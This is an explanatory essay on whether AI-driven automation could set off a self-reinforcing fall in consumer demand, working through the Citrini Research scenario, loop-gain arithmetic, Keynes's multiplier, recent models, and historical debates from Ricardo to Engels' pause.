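# How to tell a self-reinforcing automation demand spiral from an ordinary adjustment

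## The worry that automation will cut the spending firms depend on

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It lets an economy produce more with the same effort, but some people lose their jobs. Usually the economy recovers as goods become cheaper, firms invest, new kinds of work appear, and governments support some of those who lost out. An *ordinary adjustment* is a period of job loss and reallocation after which spending and employment recover. It may still take years and ruin many careers.

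People have long worried that automation could cut the spending firms depend on, because the workers who lose their wages are also customers. If enough of them spend less, firms lose sales, and if firms respond by automating more, more customers lose their wages. A *demand spiral* is a fall in spending in which each round causes another at least as large, until something outside the loop stops it. Demand spirals and ordinary adjustments both begin with layoffs and disappointing sales, so they are hard to tell apart early.

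### Spending, income and work

Aggregate demand is total spending on what an economy produces. It equals spending by households, governments and foreign customers, plus firms' spending on equipment and buildings, minus spending on imports. A family's restaurant bill and the restaurant's purchase of a new oven both count.

One person's spending is another person's income. When a family pays $80 for dinner at a restaurant, the money goes to the owner, the cook and the suppliers, who then spend part of it. When the family stays home, all of these people have a little less to spend. A cut in spending therefore spreads, but it normally shrinks at each step, because people who lose income draw on savings, pay less tax or collect unemployment benefits, and so cut their own spending by less than they lost.

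How fast spending shrinks depends largely on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. Somebody who gets a $100 bonus and spends $90 of it has an MPC of 0.9. Households without savings tend to have a high MPC and rich households a low one, so the same loss of income reduces sales more when it falls on households without savings.

The labor share is the fraction of output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. A firm that adds $100 of value to the materials it buys and pays its staff $60 has a labor share of 60 percent. If it installs software, produces the same output but pays its staff $50, the share falls to 50 percent. The other $10 goes to the owners or the software supplier, and the effect on total spending depends on what they do with it.

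Economists usually describe automation in terms of tasks rather than whole jobs. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks from workers, as when software answers calls that a clerk used to take. Reinstatement happens when new tasks appear for workers, as when the web created a need for web designers. In a speech published in May 2025 by the Federal Reserve (2025), the US central bank, the speaker expected artificial intelligence (AI) to do both, with humans performing the new tasks "at least initially", and said the net effect on employment would depend on the relative size of these forces. That qualification matters because new tasks help workers only until machines take those over too.

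A recession differs from technological unemployment. In a recession, spending and output fall across much of the economy. A hotel might lay off receptionists because it has fewer guests, then need them again when guests return. In technological unemployment, people lose work because machines do it. If the hotel replaced its receptionists with check-in screens, more guests would do little to bring those jobs back. The worry about a demand spiral is that technological unemployment will cut spending enough to cause a recession, which will then speed up automation.

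### The Citrini scenario

This argument reached a wide audience through *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that the investment research firm Citrini Research posted online on February 22, 2026. Alap Shah, an outside co-author, supplied the idea. The essay is a fictional memo to investors, dated June 30, 2028, that looks back on a crisis. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The labor share of national income has fallen from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent.

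The story starts well. Early in 2026 companies lay off office workers whom AI can replace, profit margins widen, share prices rise, and the companies put the profits back into AI. The trouble comes from what follows, which can be set out as a circle:

1. AI becomes more capable and cheaper.
2. Companies need fewer office workers and lay some of them off.
3. The workers who have lost their jobs spend less.
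4. Companies that sell to consumers sell less, and their margins shrink.
5. To protect those margins, companies put more money into AI, which improves further and allows more layoffs.

This circle depends mainly on two links. The *spending link* is the step from lost wage income to lower total spending, and the *return link* is the step from weaker sales to faster automation. Without the return link, there would still be layoffs and perhaps a recession, but weaker sales would not speed up automation.

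In Citrini Research's memo, automation cuts spending largely because the people losing their jobs are well paid. Office workers make up half of employment in the memo and account for roughly three quarters of discretionary consumer spending (purchases that people can put off, such as holidays and restaurant meals). One character, a product manager on $180,000 a year, loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Others do the same, and the extra drivers and service workers push down the pay of those already there. Spending falls late because people with savings keep up their usual spending for two or three quarters, so the problem shows up in official figures only when it is well advanced.

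The essay also estimates that a 2 percent fall in office employment cuts discretionary spending by about 3 to 4 percent. The layoffs alone would have a much smaller effect. If office workers account for 75 percent of such spending and 2 percent of them stop it altogether, the total falls by 1.5 percent. The rest of the fall must come from the highest earners losing their jobs first, or from people who still have jobs saving more out of fear. Citrini Research's scenario includes both. Neither is absurd, but the estimate depends on them.

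The clearest example of the return link is ServiceNow, a real software company that charges per user. In the story, customers that cut 15 percent of their staff cancel 15 percent of their licenses. ServiceNow's growth slows, so it cuts its own workforce and spends the savings on the technology that is hurting it. Each company acts sensibly, but together they make things worse for one another.

Citrini Research calls the result "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". (Engineers would call it positive feedback, since the loop amplifies a disturbance; "negative" here means harmful.) The lack of a brake is the essay's boldest claim, and Citrini defends it by arguing that several things that normally stop a downturn would not stop this one.

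Citrini Research describes a scenario in which the usual checks on a downturn fail. Recessions tend to cure themselves. When builders put up too many houses, construction slows, interest rates come down, and construction picks up again. Nothing similar happens in the scenario, because AI keeps improving whatever the state of the economy. Technology has destroyed jobs and created more of them for two centuries, but every new job needed a human to do it, and in the scenario AI can do most of the new ones too. Spending on AI can also grow while sales fall. In the memo's example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million while its AI budget has quadrupled, so AI suppliers can prosper in a shrinking economy. Interest rate cuts can calm financial markets,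 but an AI agent would still do the product manager's work for $200 a month.

The company in that example saves $15 million a year by making the switch, and it would save the same amount if its sales were booming. This makes the example a much weaker illustration of a spiral, in which weak sales must make companies automate sooner or further than they otherwise would. The essay gives no estimate of how much sooner or further, so readers cannot work out the *loop gain*, the size of each round of lost spending divided by the round before. The claim that there is "no natural brake" therefore remains an assumption.

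Financial losses then speed up the downturn in the memo's scenario. Private lenders have made large loans to software companies, expecting customers to keep renewing their subscriptions. These loans start to default in 2027. Life insurers hold many of them, so the losses reach the savings of ordinary households. A market crash follows in November 2027. By mid-2028 the memo's main worry is the $13 trillion US mortgage market, where borrowers with excellent credit records took out loans based on salaries they no longer earn. This part of the scenario is close to a conventional financial crisis, and any large and lasting loss of income among homeowners could cause it, whether or not weak sales lead to more automation.

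Citrini Research calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare readers for unlikely but very bad outcomes, and attaches no probability to it. The essay ends by returning to February 2026, when by its own account the harmful loops had not begun, and Citrini adds that it is certain some of the events described will not happen. The essay is therefore best read as a hypothesis. It is useful because it lays out a specific sequence of events, and readers can check each step.

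### How markets and critics responded

On Monday, February 23, the day after the essay appeared, the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed down 1.7 percent, the S&P 500 1.0 percent and the Nasdaq 1.1 percent, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the week's losses may have come partly from a made-up story, which would be a first for Wall Street.

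The evidence suggests at most that the essay was partly responsible for the selling. President Trump had announced over the weekend that he would raise a temporary tariff on imports from 10 to 15 percent, and investors were also selling on that news. The market had also feared AI before the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent on February 12, ten days before the essay, as investors dumped companies that AI might harm.

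The movements of single shares are a little more informative. *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Trading Economics, 2026) reports that IBM had the day's largest fall, about 13 percent, after the AI company Anthropic presented new coding tools. American Express fell about 7 percent after research warned of widespread job losses from AI, which fits the essay, where American Express suffers more than the other card companies. But *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that stocks named in the essay had fallen sharply and gave as examples Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, none of which Citrini Research mentions. Even the fall in American Express doesn't clearly show that investors believed in the spiral. In the scenario, the company loses cardholders to layoffs, but it also loses fees because AI shopping agents find cheaper ways to pay, and an investor could fear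 the loss of fees without expecting the layoffs.

The best-known rebuttal came within the week from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in a note by its strategist Frank Flight. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. Those figures are reasonable evidence that the crisis had not already started, but they are not evidence against the scenario itself, in which postings collapse only in the last months of 2026.

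Flight's more fundamental argument is that computing costs would limit automation. Replacing office workers on the scale of the scenario would take vastly more computing power than companies now use. Rising demand would push up its price, and companies would keep a person wherever the computing for a task cost more. Citrini Research assumes instead that AI becomes cheaper every quarter however much of it companies buy. The two sides therefore disagree about how the cost of doing a task by machine changes as the number of such tasks grows, which can be measured. Flight also objected to the essay's notion of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates among consumers, arguing that profits too get spent, invested or taxed.

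### The decision facing a policymaker

Central bankers were already considering the subject as a practical problem. As described in a speech from the Philadelphia Fed (2026), the standard response when a shock to demand threatens high unemployment is for the central bank to set its interest rate below neutral, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Cheaper borrowing encourages spending, which brings back jobs.

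On February 24, two days after the Citrini essay, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that growth could stay strong while AI pushed unemployment up (Federal Reserve, 2026). The extra unemployment might then not be slack, meaning idle capacity that more spending would put back to work, and lower interest rates might not reduce it without adding to inflation. Cook thought education and workforce policy could be better suited to the problem. Citrini Research also doubts how well rate cuts would work, but for a nearly opposite reason. Cook was describing an economy in which spending may be sufficient, whereas in Citrini's scenario spending is badly short and cheap credit does not address the cause.

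By November 2026 the Federal Reserve's staff had begun to sketch their own scenarios, which the chair, Kevin Warsh, presented as illustrations, not forecasts. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) describes three. In the best, workers and owners share the gains, and the country stays near full employment. In the second, growth is fast but automation replaces some jobs, and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI disappoints, share prices fall, the economy slows, and unemployment rises by more. The worst of the three for jobs therefore comes from AI failing, while the damage in the Citrini scenario comes from AI succeeding. Someone watching only the unemployment rate could not tell these cases apart for some time.

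In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (2026), John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges for economic policymakers. Some governments have begun to collect better data. In June 2026, California began publishing unemployment claims by how exposed the claimant's occupation is to AI (Office of the Governor of California, 2026). A co-author of the accompanying report saw no evidence of large-scale AI layoffs in the state. These figures help show who is losing work, but not whether the lost spending is coming back.

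Suppose a finance ministry sees unemployment claims rising among accountants and programmers, and consumer spending soft for two consecutive quarters. If cheaper goods, new investment and new work are already making up for the lost wages, a large stimulus may do little except raise prices, and the money would be better spent on helping people change jobs. If each round of lost spending is causing another just as large, a ministry that waits for certainty will have a larger shortfall in demand to make up when it acts. The ministry needs to know which case it faces and what to measure to find out in time.

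## What makes a fall in demand self-reinforcing

Whether the finance ministry faces an ordinary adjustment or a demand spiral depends on how much further spending the first loss takes with it.

### Loop gain

Suppose firms replace some of their staff with software, and the people who lose their jobs cut their spending by $100 million a year in a first round of cuts. Shops and restaurants then sell less, and the people who lose income as a result cut their spending in a second round. The loop gain is the size of each round divided by the size of the one before. The table shows what follows from the same first round at three loop gains, in millions of dollars.

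| Loop gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total after four rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 187.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 81 | 72.9 | 343.9 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 464.1 | no limit |

The gain is the size of each round of lost demand relative to the round before. When it is below one, the rounds shrink and the total loss approaches a limit equal to the first loss divided by one minus the gain. At a gain of 0.9 that limit is ten times the first loss, so a fall in demand that dies out can still do great damage. At exactly one, every round is the same size, so the total keeps growing steadily. Above one, each round is larger than the last.

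After four rounds, the totals at 0.9 and 1.1 are about 344 and 464. Someone who saw only those two figures would call both downturns severe and might think the worse one had begun with a bigger shock. The sizes of successive rounds are a better guide, because each round is a tenth smaller than the last at 0.9 and a tenth larger at 1.1. By the tenth round, the totals are about 651 and 1,594.

The size of the first loss is a poor guide to whether a fall in demand is self-reinforcing. With a first loss of 300 and a gain of 0.5, the total loss is 562.5 after four rounds, which is worse than anything in the table, but it can never exceed 600. With a first loss of 10 and a gain of 1.1, the total is about 46 after four rounds, but it passes 600 in the twenty-first.

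The ratio is hard to observe, partly because the rounds may be slow. In the Citrini Research scenario, savings delay the fall in spending by two or three quarters. If every round took that long, the fourth would arrive six to nine quarters after the first. Until then, an economist would have at most two ratios to go on, both blurred by ordinary noise in the data.

Losses can also grow for reasons outside the loop. Suppose the gain is only 0.5, but AI improves and directly causes new losses of 100, 150, 200 and 250 in four successive rounds. Adding half of each previous round's total gives total losses of 100, 200, 300 and 400. Spending falls by more each time, as it would in a spiral, but each loss causes a further loss only half its size. If AI stopped improving, the next losses would be 200 and then 100. Loop gain counts only the spending lost *because* earlier spending was lost, and a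 chart of falling sales alone can't separate that from the direct effect of better technology.

### The multiplier and the automation part

Part of the gain comes from a process that also occurs in ordinary recessions. Sales fall, firms lay people off, those people buy less, and sales fall again. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), measured this effect with the multiplier, the total change in income divided by the change in investment that caused it. A multiplier of *k* corresponds to a loop gain of 1 − 1/*k*. If people spend nine-tenths of any extra income, the multiplier is 10 and the gain is 0.9. Keynes wrote that if they spent all of it, there would be "no point of stability".

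In practice, some of the money leaks out of the chain at each step. Keynes guessed that a typical modern economy would have a multiplier of not much less than 5 if it had no foreign trade and other consumers paid for unemployment relief. The multiplier might be only 2 or 3 if trade accounted for a fifth of consumption and borrowed money paid for up to half the normal consumption of the unemployed. These multipliers imply a gain of about 0.8 in the first economy and between 0.5 and 0.67 in the second.

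Modern evidence points to similar or lower values. Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, reviewed studies of how government spending affects different regions and concluded that the national multiplier is 1.7 or above when the central bank does not react. A multiplier of 1.7 means a gain of about 0.4. That estimate is a lower bound, and the multiplier could be higher in a deep slump, but it would have to reach 10 for the gain to reach 0.9.

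When sales fall, firms respond by automating work they would otherwise have left to people, and those people lose wage income. Few of them get their jobs back when customers return, as with hotel receptionists replaced by check-in screens, so their spending stays lower after the original cause of the fall in sales has gone.

Only the automation part of the spiral would be new. Economists have long known that the multiplier works in both directions, and on the evidence it is too weak to make each round of the fall larger than the last. Keynes took a country's equipment and "existing technique" as given. He accepted that these change, but left the effects of such changes out of his analysis. The alleged spiral depends on something he left out, which is that technique changes *in response to* weak sales.

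The two parts add up, so the multiplier shows how strong the automation part would have to be. If the ordinary gain is 0.4, the automation part must supply another 0.6 for the total to reach one. Each dollar of lost sales would have to lead, through extra automation, to another 60 cents of lost spending in the next round. If workers spend 85 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 35, moving a dollar of income from workers to owners cuts spending by 50 cents. To cut spending by 60 cents, firms would have to move $1.20 of wages to owners for every dollar of sales they lose. Even if owners spent nothing, firms would still have to move about 70 cents.

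That condition is hard to meet. A firm that loses $1 million in sales would have to cut $700,000 to $1.2 million from its annual payroll by automating work that it would not have automated anyway. Some firms might do so, particularly if they had put off a large reorganization until a bad year forced it on them, but the average firm seems less likely to. The condition would be easier to meet if the ordinary gain were higher, for instance because people who feared losing their jobs saved more or because lenders cut back. At an ordinary gain of 0.8, the required cut falls to about $240,000 to $400,000. A financial crisis could therefore make an automation spiral possible in an economy where it otherwise would not be.

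### Four outcomes that people call a spiral

In an absorbed shock, new spending makes up for most or all of the first loss before it spreads far. If displaced workers cut spending by 100 and cheaper goods, new investment or lower interest rates add 80 elsewhere, only the remaining 20 leads to further cuts in spending. Central banks can help bring this about. In the model in *Macroeconomic policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), looser monetary policy can turn an AI slump into a boom, with some added inflation, unless interest rates are already as low as they can go.

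An amplified but temporary downturn is worse because the gain is high enough for the first loss to spread widely, but the downturn eventually reverses. Keynes thought that most downturns were of this kind. Buildings and machines wear out, so firms that stop investing eventually need to start again, and recovery follows. Writing during the Great Depression, he described the economies of the 1930s as "not violently unstable", but warned that this stability was a fact of observation, not a law.

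The third outcome is a permanently lower steady state, in which spending stops falling but does not recover. Keynes wrote of economies that stayed for long periods in "a chronic condition of sub-normal activity". The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, gives an example with automation as the cause. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents, while some basic spending does not depend on current income. At first workers receive 60 percent of income and the economy produces 100. AI then reduces their share to 5 percent and cuts prices by 30 percent. Lower prices raise basic spending only from 38 to 40, because people want only so much more of the same goods. Output falls by nearly 48 percent, although the economy could produce far more than before.

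Adding investment makes Imas's result worse. To keep output at 100, firms would have to invest more than half of it, up from 15 percent, and few would do that without customers. Output falls to about 37 and then stops falling, because the labor share drops only once, for reasons outside the loop, and weak sales cause no further automation. Imas considers the conditions too extreme to hold in practice, since they require almost complete automation, people who run out of things to want, and governments that do nothing.

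The model in *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) reaches a lower steady state through a process that does include the return link. It describes a region of service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all already use AI. Each firm either keeps its full team, which lets it charge more, or automates part of the team's work, which saves on payroll but means paying an outside AI company for every job. A team costs the same whether business is good or bad, so keeping the full team is worthwhile only if sales are high enough. Sales depend partly on what the other firms' employees spend.

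Some made-up numbers that fit their equations show how this works. Suppose a full team costs $100,000 and automation removes half of that cost. A firm with a full team keeps 80 cents of each sales dollar after paying for AI, and an automated firm keeps 60. Clients outside the region spend $210,000 at each firm whatever happens, and local employees spend half their wages at local firms. The owners live elsewhere.

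If every firm keeps its team, each sells $260,000 and makes a profit of $108,000. A firm that automated alone would make $106,000, so none does. If every firm automates, each sells $235,000 and makes $91,000, while a firm that rebuilt its team alone would make $88,000. Both situations are therefore stable, but all the firms are better off in the first. The tipping point comes where 60 percent of firms still have full teams. Below it, any firm that gets the chance to reorganize will automate, which reduces sales for the others.

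In this model, a small improvement in AI can have a large effect. If automated firms keep 60.5 cents of each sales dollar instead of 60, the tipping point rises from 60 percent of firms keeping their teams to about 86 percent. A region where 80 percent of firms had kept their teams would have been safe before the improvement, but would now slide to full automation even if AI never improved again.

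The slide still stops once every firm has automated what it can, and by then sales have fallen by just under 10 percent. Each round of lost spending is also smaller than the one before. If a tenth of the remaining firms can reorganize each quarter, the number of teams left to cut falls by a tenth each quarter, and so does the new loss of spending. An observer who compared each quarter's new loss with the previous quarter's would measure a ratio of 0.9 and might conclude that the trouble was passing, even though the region was heading for a position from which it would not recover by itself. A ratio below 1 therefore rules out a runaway fall but not a trap. Ruling out a trap also requires evidence that spending and jobs are coming back.

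When Banerjee and Wang let firms look ahead, expectations can also determine whether a region recovers or declines from the same starting number of teams. Firms rebuild if they expect sales to recover and automate if they expect sales to fall. The model's main weakness as a guide to a whole country is that it describes a region, where payments to the AI company leave the local economy. In the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, much of that money would stay in the country, and its effect on spending would depend on who received it and what they did with it.

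*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows a related problem, in which competing firms automate more than is good for them jointly because each bears only part of the resulting loss of sales. This can happen without each round being larger than the last.

The fourth outcome, a runaway fall with a gain of one or more, is the only one that meets the definition of a demand spiral. Keynes wrote that if people cut their spending by as much as their income fell, a small drop in investment would reduce demand again and again until "no one at all was employed". He thought there might be a range in which economies were unstable in this way, but that it was probably narrow.

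### What would end a runaway fall

A runaway fall could stop before demand reached zero. Its gain would probably decline as it went on, and once the gain dropped below one, each round would be smaller than the last.

A self-reinforcing fall would eventually lose force, partly because firms would run out of tasks to automate. Suppose the gain is 1.1, with 0.4 from ordinary effects and 0.7 from automation. Firms presumably automate the easiest tasks first, so each lost sale leads them to replace fewer people as the fall continues. Once the automation part drops below 0.6, the total gain is below 1 and each round of the fall is smaller than the last, even though people still do many of the tasks. Citrini Research would answer that AI keeps improving and so can do more and more tasks. That could postpone the limit for a long time but not remove it, because each worker's wage can be lost only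 once.

Government payments to people who lose income also reduce the gain. If the government replaces a fifth of the income lost in each round, and people spend that money as they spent their wages, a gain of 1.1 becomes 0.88. In this example, replacing more than about 9 percent would bring the gain below one. The money has to come from borrowing or from people who would not have spent it, since otherwise the payments only move the loss to someone else. The payments also have to start early, because those that begin in the fifth round reduce later losses but do not by themselves restore the spending already lost.

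The last limit on a fall in demand is spending that never depended on wages. Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income and buy nothing. The owners still eat 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, so demand settles at 200, although the machines could produce 10,000. This is terrible for the workers, but demand falls no further. Real economies have a much higher floor, because pensioners, governments, foreign customers and owners all continue to buy things.

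Moving income to owners also weakens the multiplier. In Imas's numerical example, the whole economy spends 62 cents of an extra dollar at the start but about 24 cents once the labor share has collapsed, so each further loss spreads much less. After such a collapse, demand would be lower but harder to reduce further, so the economy would be more likely to settle at a permanently lower steady state than to keep falling.

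### Chen's model of the spiral

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, which Xupeng Chen of New York University posted in March 2026, attempts to put the whole loop into equations and find the point at which it becomes explosive. It starts with consumption. Chen assumes that people spend 85 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income, so consumption as a share of output is

0.85 × labor share + 0.15 × (1 − labor share).

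When the labor share falls by one percentage point, consumption falls by 0.7 percent of output, assuming that 15 percent of capital income is consumed. Chen acknowledges that this share is low, since other research finds 30 to 40 percent, and chose it to make the test more severe. At 35 percent, consumption would fall by only 0.5 percent of output.

In the next equations, weak consumption leads to more automation, because firms automate faster to protect their margins when demand falls below what they expected. The labor share changes for three reasons. AI replaces workers directly, and the faster its capability grows, the faster it replaces them. Weak demand makes firms replace more workers, an effect whose strength Chen sets at 0.30. New tasks for people push the labor share back up.

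Three outcomes follow, depending on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, new tasks keep up with the ones machines take over. If it improves faster, the labor share falls, but the fall limits itself. Above a threshold rate, the fall becomes explosive and the labor share falls toward zero.

Chen ran the model with AI capability growing at 5, 20 and 40 percent a year. At 5 percent, the labor share declines gradually, much as it has in the past. At 20 percent, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, and at 40 percent by 15 to 30 percent. Chen compares these figures with the 5 percent fall in the 2007 to 2009 recession, although that fall took only a year and a half. When capability grows at 20 percent, large transfers that begin within half a year keep the labor share, which starts at 56 percent, above 40 percent. Smaller transfers that begin after more than two years fail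 to prevent a fall of more than 40 percent.

Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of parameter values. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers and demand did not fall dramatically. In about 14 percent of runs, demand ended up more than 30 percent short. That share depends on the ranges Chen chose for the parameters, so it isn't the probability of such a shortfall, although Chen likens it to the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade. There is also no direct evidence for the strength of the return link. Chen set it so that the model would match how fast the labor share fell in past periods of rapid automation, and other causes may have contributed to those declines.

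The derivation of the threshold has a more serious problem. Suppose the labor share falls slightly below its expected path. In Chen's equations, consumption is then lower than firms expected, margins shrink, firms automate faster, and the labor share falls further. This feedback widens the gap between the labor share and its expected path, and its sign in the calculation should reflect that. If margin pressure moved one for one with lost consumption, the feedback alone would make the gap grow at a rate of 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21 a year.

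In the proof, Chen linearizes the equations, approximating them for small deviations, and gives the feedback a minus sign. With that sign, the gap closes and weak demand protects workers from automation, which contradicts both the equations and the story they are meant to describe. Chen also remarks that weaker feedback would raise the threshold, which makes sense only if feedback is destabilizing. The stated threshold therefore does not follow from the model.

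The threshold does not fit the rest of the paper either. With Chen's parameter values, it is about 0.44. Growth in the most extreme simulation is only 0.40, yet Chen presents that simulation as an example of the explosive regime. Chen also assumes that AI can automate at most about 48 percent of tasks. It is hard to see how the labor share could go to zero while people still did about half of the work.

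Firms also speed up automation only when demand is lower than they expected. If sales fell steadily for several years, firms would presumably learn to expect it, and the return link would stop working even though sales were still falling. The sign error may not affect the simulations, since in Chen's account of them feedback accelerates the decline, as the original equations imply. But the simulations only illustrate what would happen if the return link were strong, so they cannot show that it is.

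In November 2026, Chen and a co-author, Shuchen Meng, replaced the March text in the preprint archive with *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, an empirical paper on a different question. Citations of the spiral model, its 14 percent figure or its eleven testable predictions refer to a superseded version.

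## How an ordinary adjustment to automation works

Economists have argued for two centuries about how spending and jobs come back after automation, and David Ricardo, one of the most famous of them, changed his mind.

### Ricardo's change of mind and Marx's reply

In 1821, the British economist David Ricardo added a chapter to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* retracting an opinion he had long supported. He had believed that machinery helped everyone, apart from some inconvenience while people and money moved between trades. He had reasoned that if the same workers could make four times as many stockings but customers wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but their employers would still have the capital that used to pay them and would hire people to make something else.

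In his new example, an employer has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers who produce food and other necessities. They produce £15,000 worth a year, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the employer has half of them build a machine instead, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 for himself and has £5,500 left for wages, so more than half of his workers lose their jobs, although he is as rich as before.

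The workers lose their jobs because the employer has put money that would have paid wages into a machine, not because sales are weak. Ricardo expected the loss to be temporary. Machines make goods cheaper, so owners can save more out of the same income, and he thought their savings would soon pay for as many jobs as before. He added that inventions usually arrive gradually and are funded with new capital, so they seldom divert capital that already employs people.

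Others held on to the opinion Ricardo had given up. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior accepted only two cases in which machinery could lower general wages. In the first, people who would otherwise have made goods for workers build machines instead, as in Ricardo's example. In the second, the machine uses up more of those goods than it produces.

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx attacked Senior and several other economists for believing that a machine always frees enough capital to employ the people it replaces, which he called the theory of compensation. In his example, a carpet maker employs 100 people at £30 a year, dismisses 50 and spends the £1,500 he saves on machinery, so no capital is freed. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ about 16 of the 50, or fewer, since some of it would have to pay for materials. Building the machinery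 gives work to mechanics, but once it is built they have no more to do until it wears out or another employer buys some.

Marx then described the spending link. The dismissed carpet makers turn "from buyers into non-buyers", so the goods they used to buy become cheaper, and if nobody else buys more, the people who make those goods lose work too. He didn't argue here that the firms making those goods would respond by buying machines, so his account here lacks the return link.

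### What can make up for the lost wages

The oldest explanation of how an economy adjusts to automation is that prices fall. Automation cuts costs, competition forces firms to pass on the savings, and customers either buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else. This requires customers who respond to lower prices and real competition, because a firm with few rivals can keep the savings. The classic objection is that dismissed workers stop buying first, so lower prices have to make up for that lost demand before they can add any. Vivarelli (2007), in *Innovation and Employment*, traces this objection to early critics such as Malthus and Sismondi.

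The evidence for this force is fairly good, though old. *New Technologies and Employment* (Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, 2025) describes a study of Italy and the United States between 1960 and 1988, in which falling prices did more than any other market force to limit job losses. Together, the market forces were enough to offset the losses in the United States but not in Italy. Evidence from single companies is less useful, because a company that automates and cuts its prices may hire more people only because it takes customers from its rivals. Vivarelli cites French data for 1986 to 1990 in which new production methods added jobs at the firms that used them but reduced employment across the industry.

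If prices don't fall, profits rise, and owners can invest them in new capacity that employs people. To offset the lost jobs, they have to invest fairly promptly and in things that need workers. The usual objection is that pessimistic firms put off investing. Marx added that each round of investment tends to buy more machinery per worker. The first objection matters more for a demand spiral, because the weak sales that make reinvestment necessary also discourage it.

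Lower wages can also help. When unemployed people accept less pay, employers find it worthwhile to hire them for work they would otherwise have given to machines. But lower wages reduce spending, as Keynesians point out, and they help only if employers can switch back from machines to people. No wage a person could live on would compete with the $200-a-month AI agent in the Citrini Research scenario.

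New products create new work. Even Marx accepted this, but he objected that the number of jobs was small. In the 1861 census for England and Wales, he counted 94,145 people in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, a little over 1 percent of about eight million workers. By comparison, 1.2 million people worked as servants. New products can also replace old ones, as smartphones replaced cameras and music players. The number of jobs a new product brings varies greatly, and Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz judge that cars created far more work than home computers did.

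### New tasks and the labor share

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, combine these forces in a single task-based account. Displacement lowers the demand for workers, while reinstatement and higher productivity raise it. Productivity has this effect because cheaper production increases output, and with it the need for people in the tasks machines cannot do.

Reinstatement differs from the other forces because it can restore the labor share, as a simplified example shows. Suppose production consists of 100 tasks, each of which always receives 1 percent of total spending, and people do 60 of them. The labor share is then 60 percent. If machines take over 10 of those tasks, the share falls to 50 percent. Total wages then recover only if output rises by a fifth, since half of 120 is the same as 60 percent of 100. Lower prices and new investment can bring about that growth,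 but the labor share stays at 50 percent. If 10 new tasks for people then replace 10 that machines were doing, the share returns to 60 percent.

The size of the saving also matters, because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person can take away a job while doing little to lower prices or raise investment. Suppose a clerk costs $100 a day and software can do the same work for $95. The clerk loses $100 a day, and customers and owners gain only $5 between them, although the software company has another $95 to spend. If the software costs $20, customers and owners gain $80.

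New tasks may not appear fast enough to replace the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, particularly in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. Many workers fared poorly in that period, but it was not a demand spiral.

### Engels' pause

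Wages lagged behind productivity for longer in industrial Britain. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this lag after Friedrich Engels, Marx's co-author, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what wages can buy) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. The labor share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its earlier level by about 1900.

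Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later rise in wages by reinvested profits. New technology needed a great deal of capital, including housing for the growing cities, and capital could not easily replace labor. Profits therefore rose, and because workers saved almost nothing, owners had to fund the investment from their income. Investment grew from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital to match the technology, wages began to rise with productivity. Population growth prolonged the pause, which disappears when Allen removes that growth from his simulation.

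This was a very slow adjustment, and some trades fared much worse than the average. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first raised the earnings of handloom weavers and drew more people into weaving, but then the power loom arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, write that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. They think this industry probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery.

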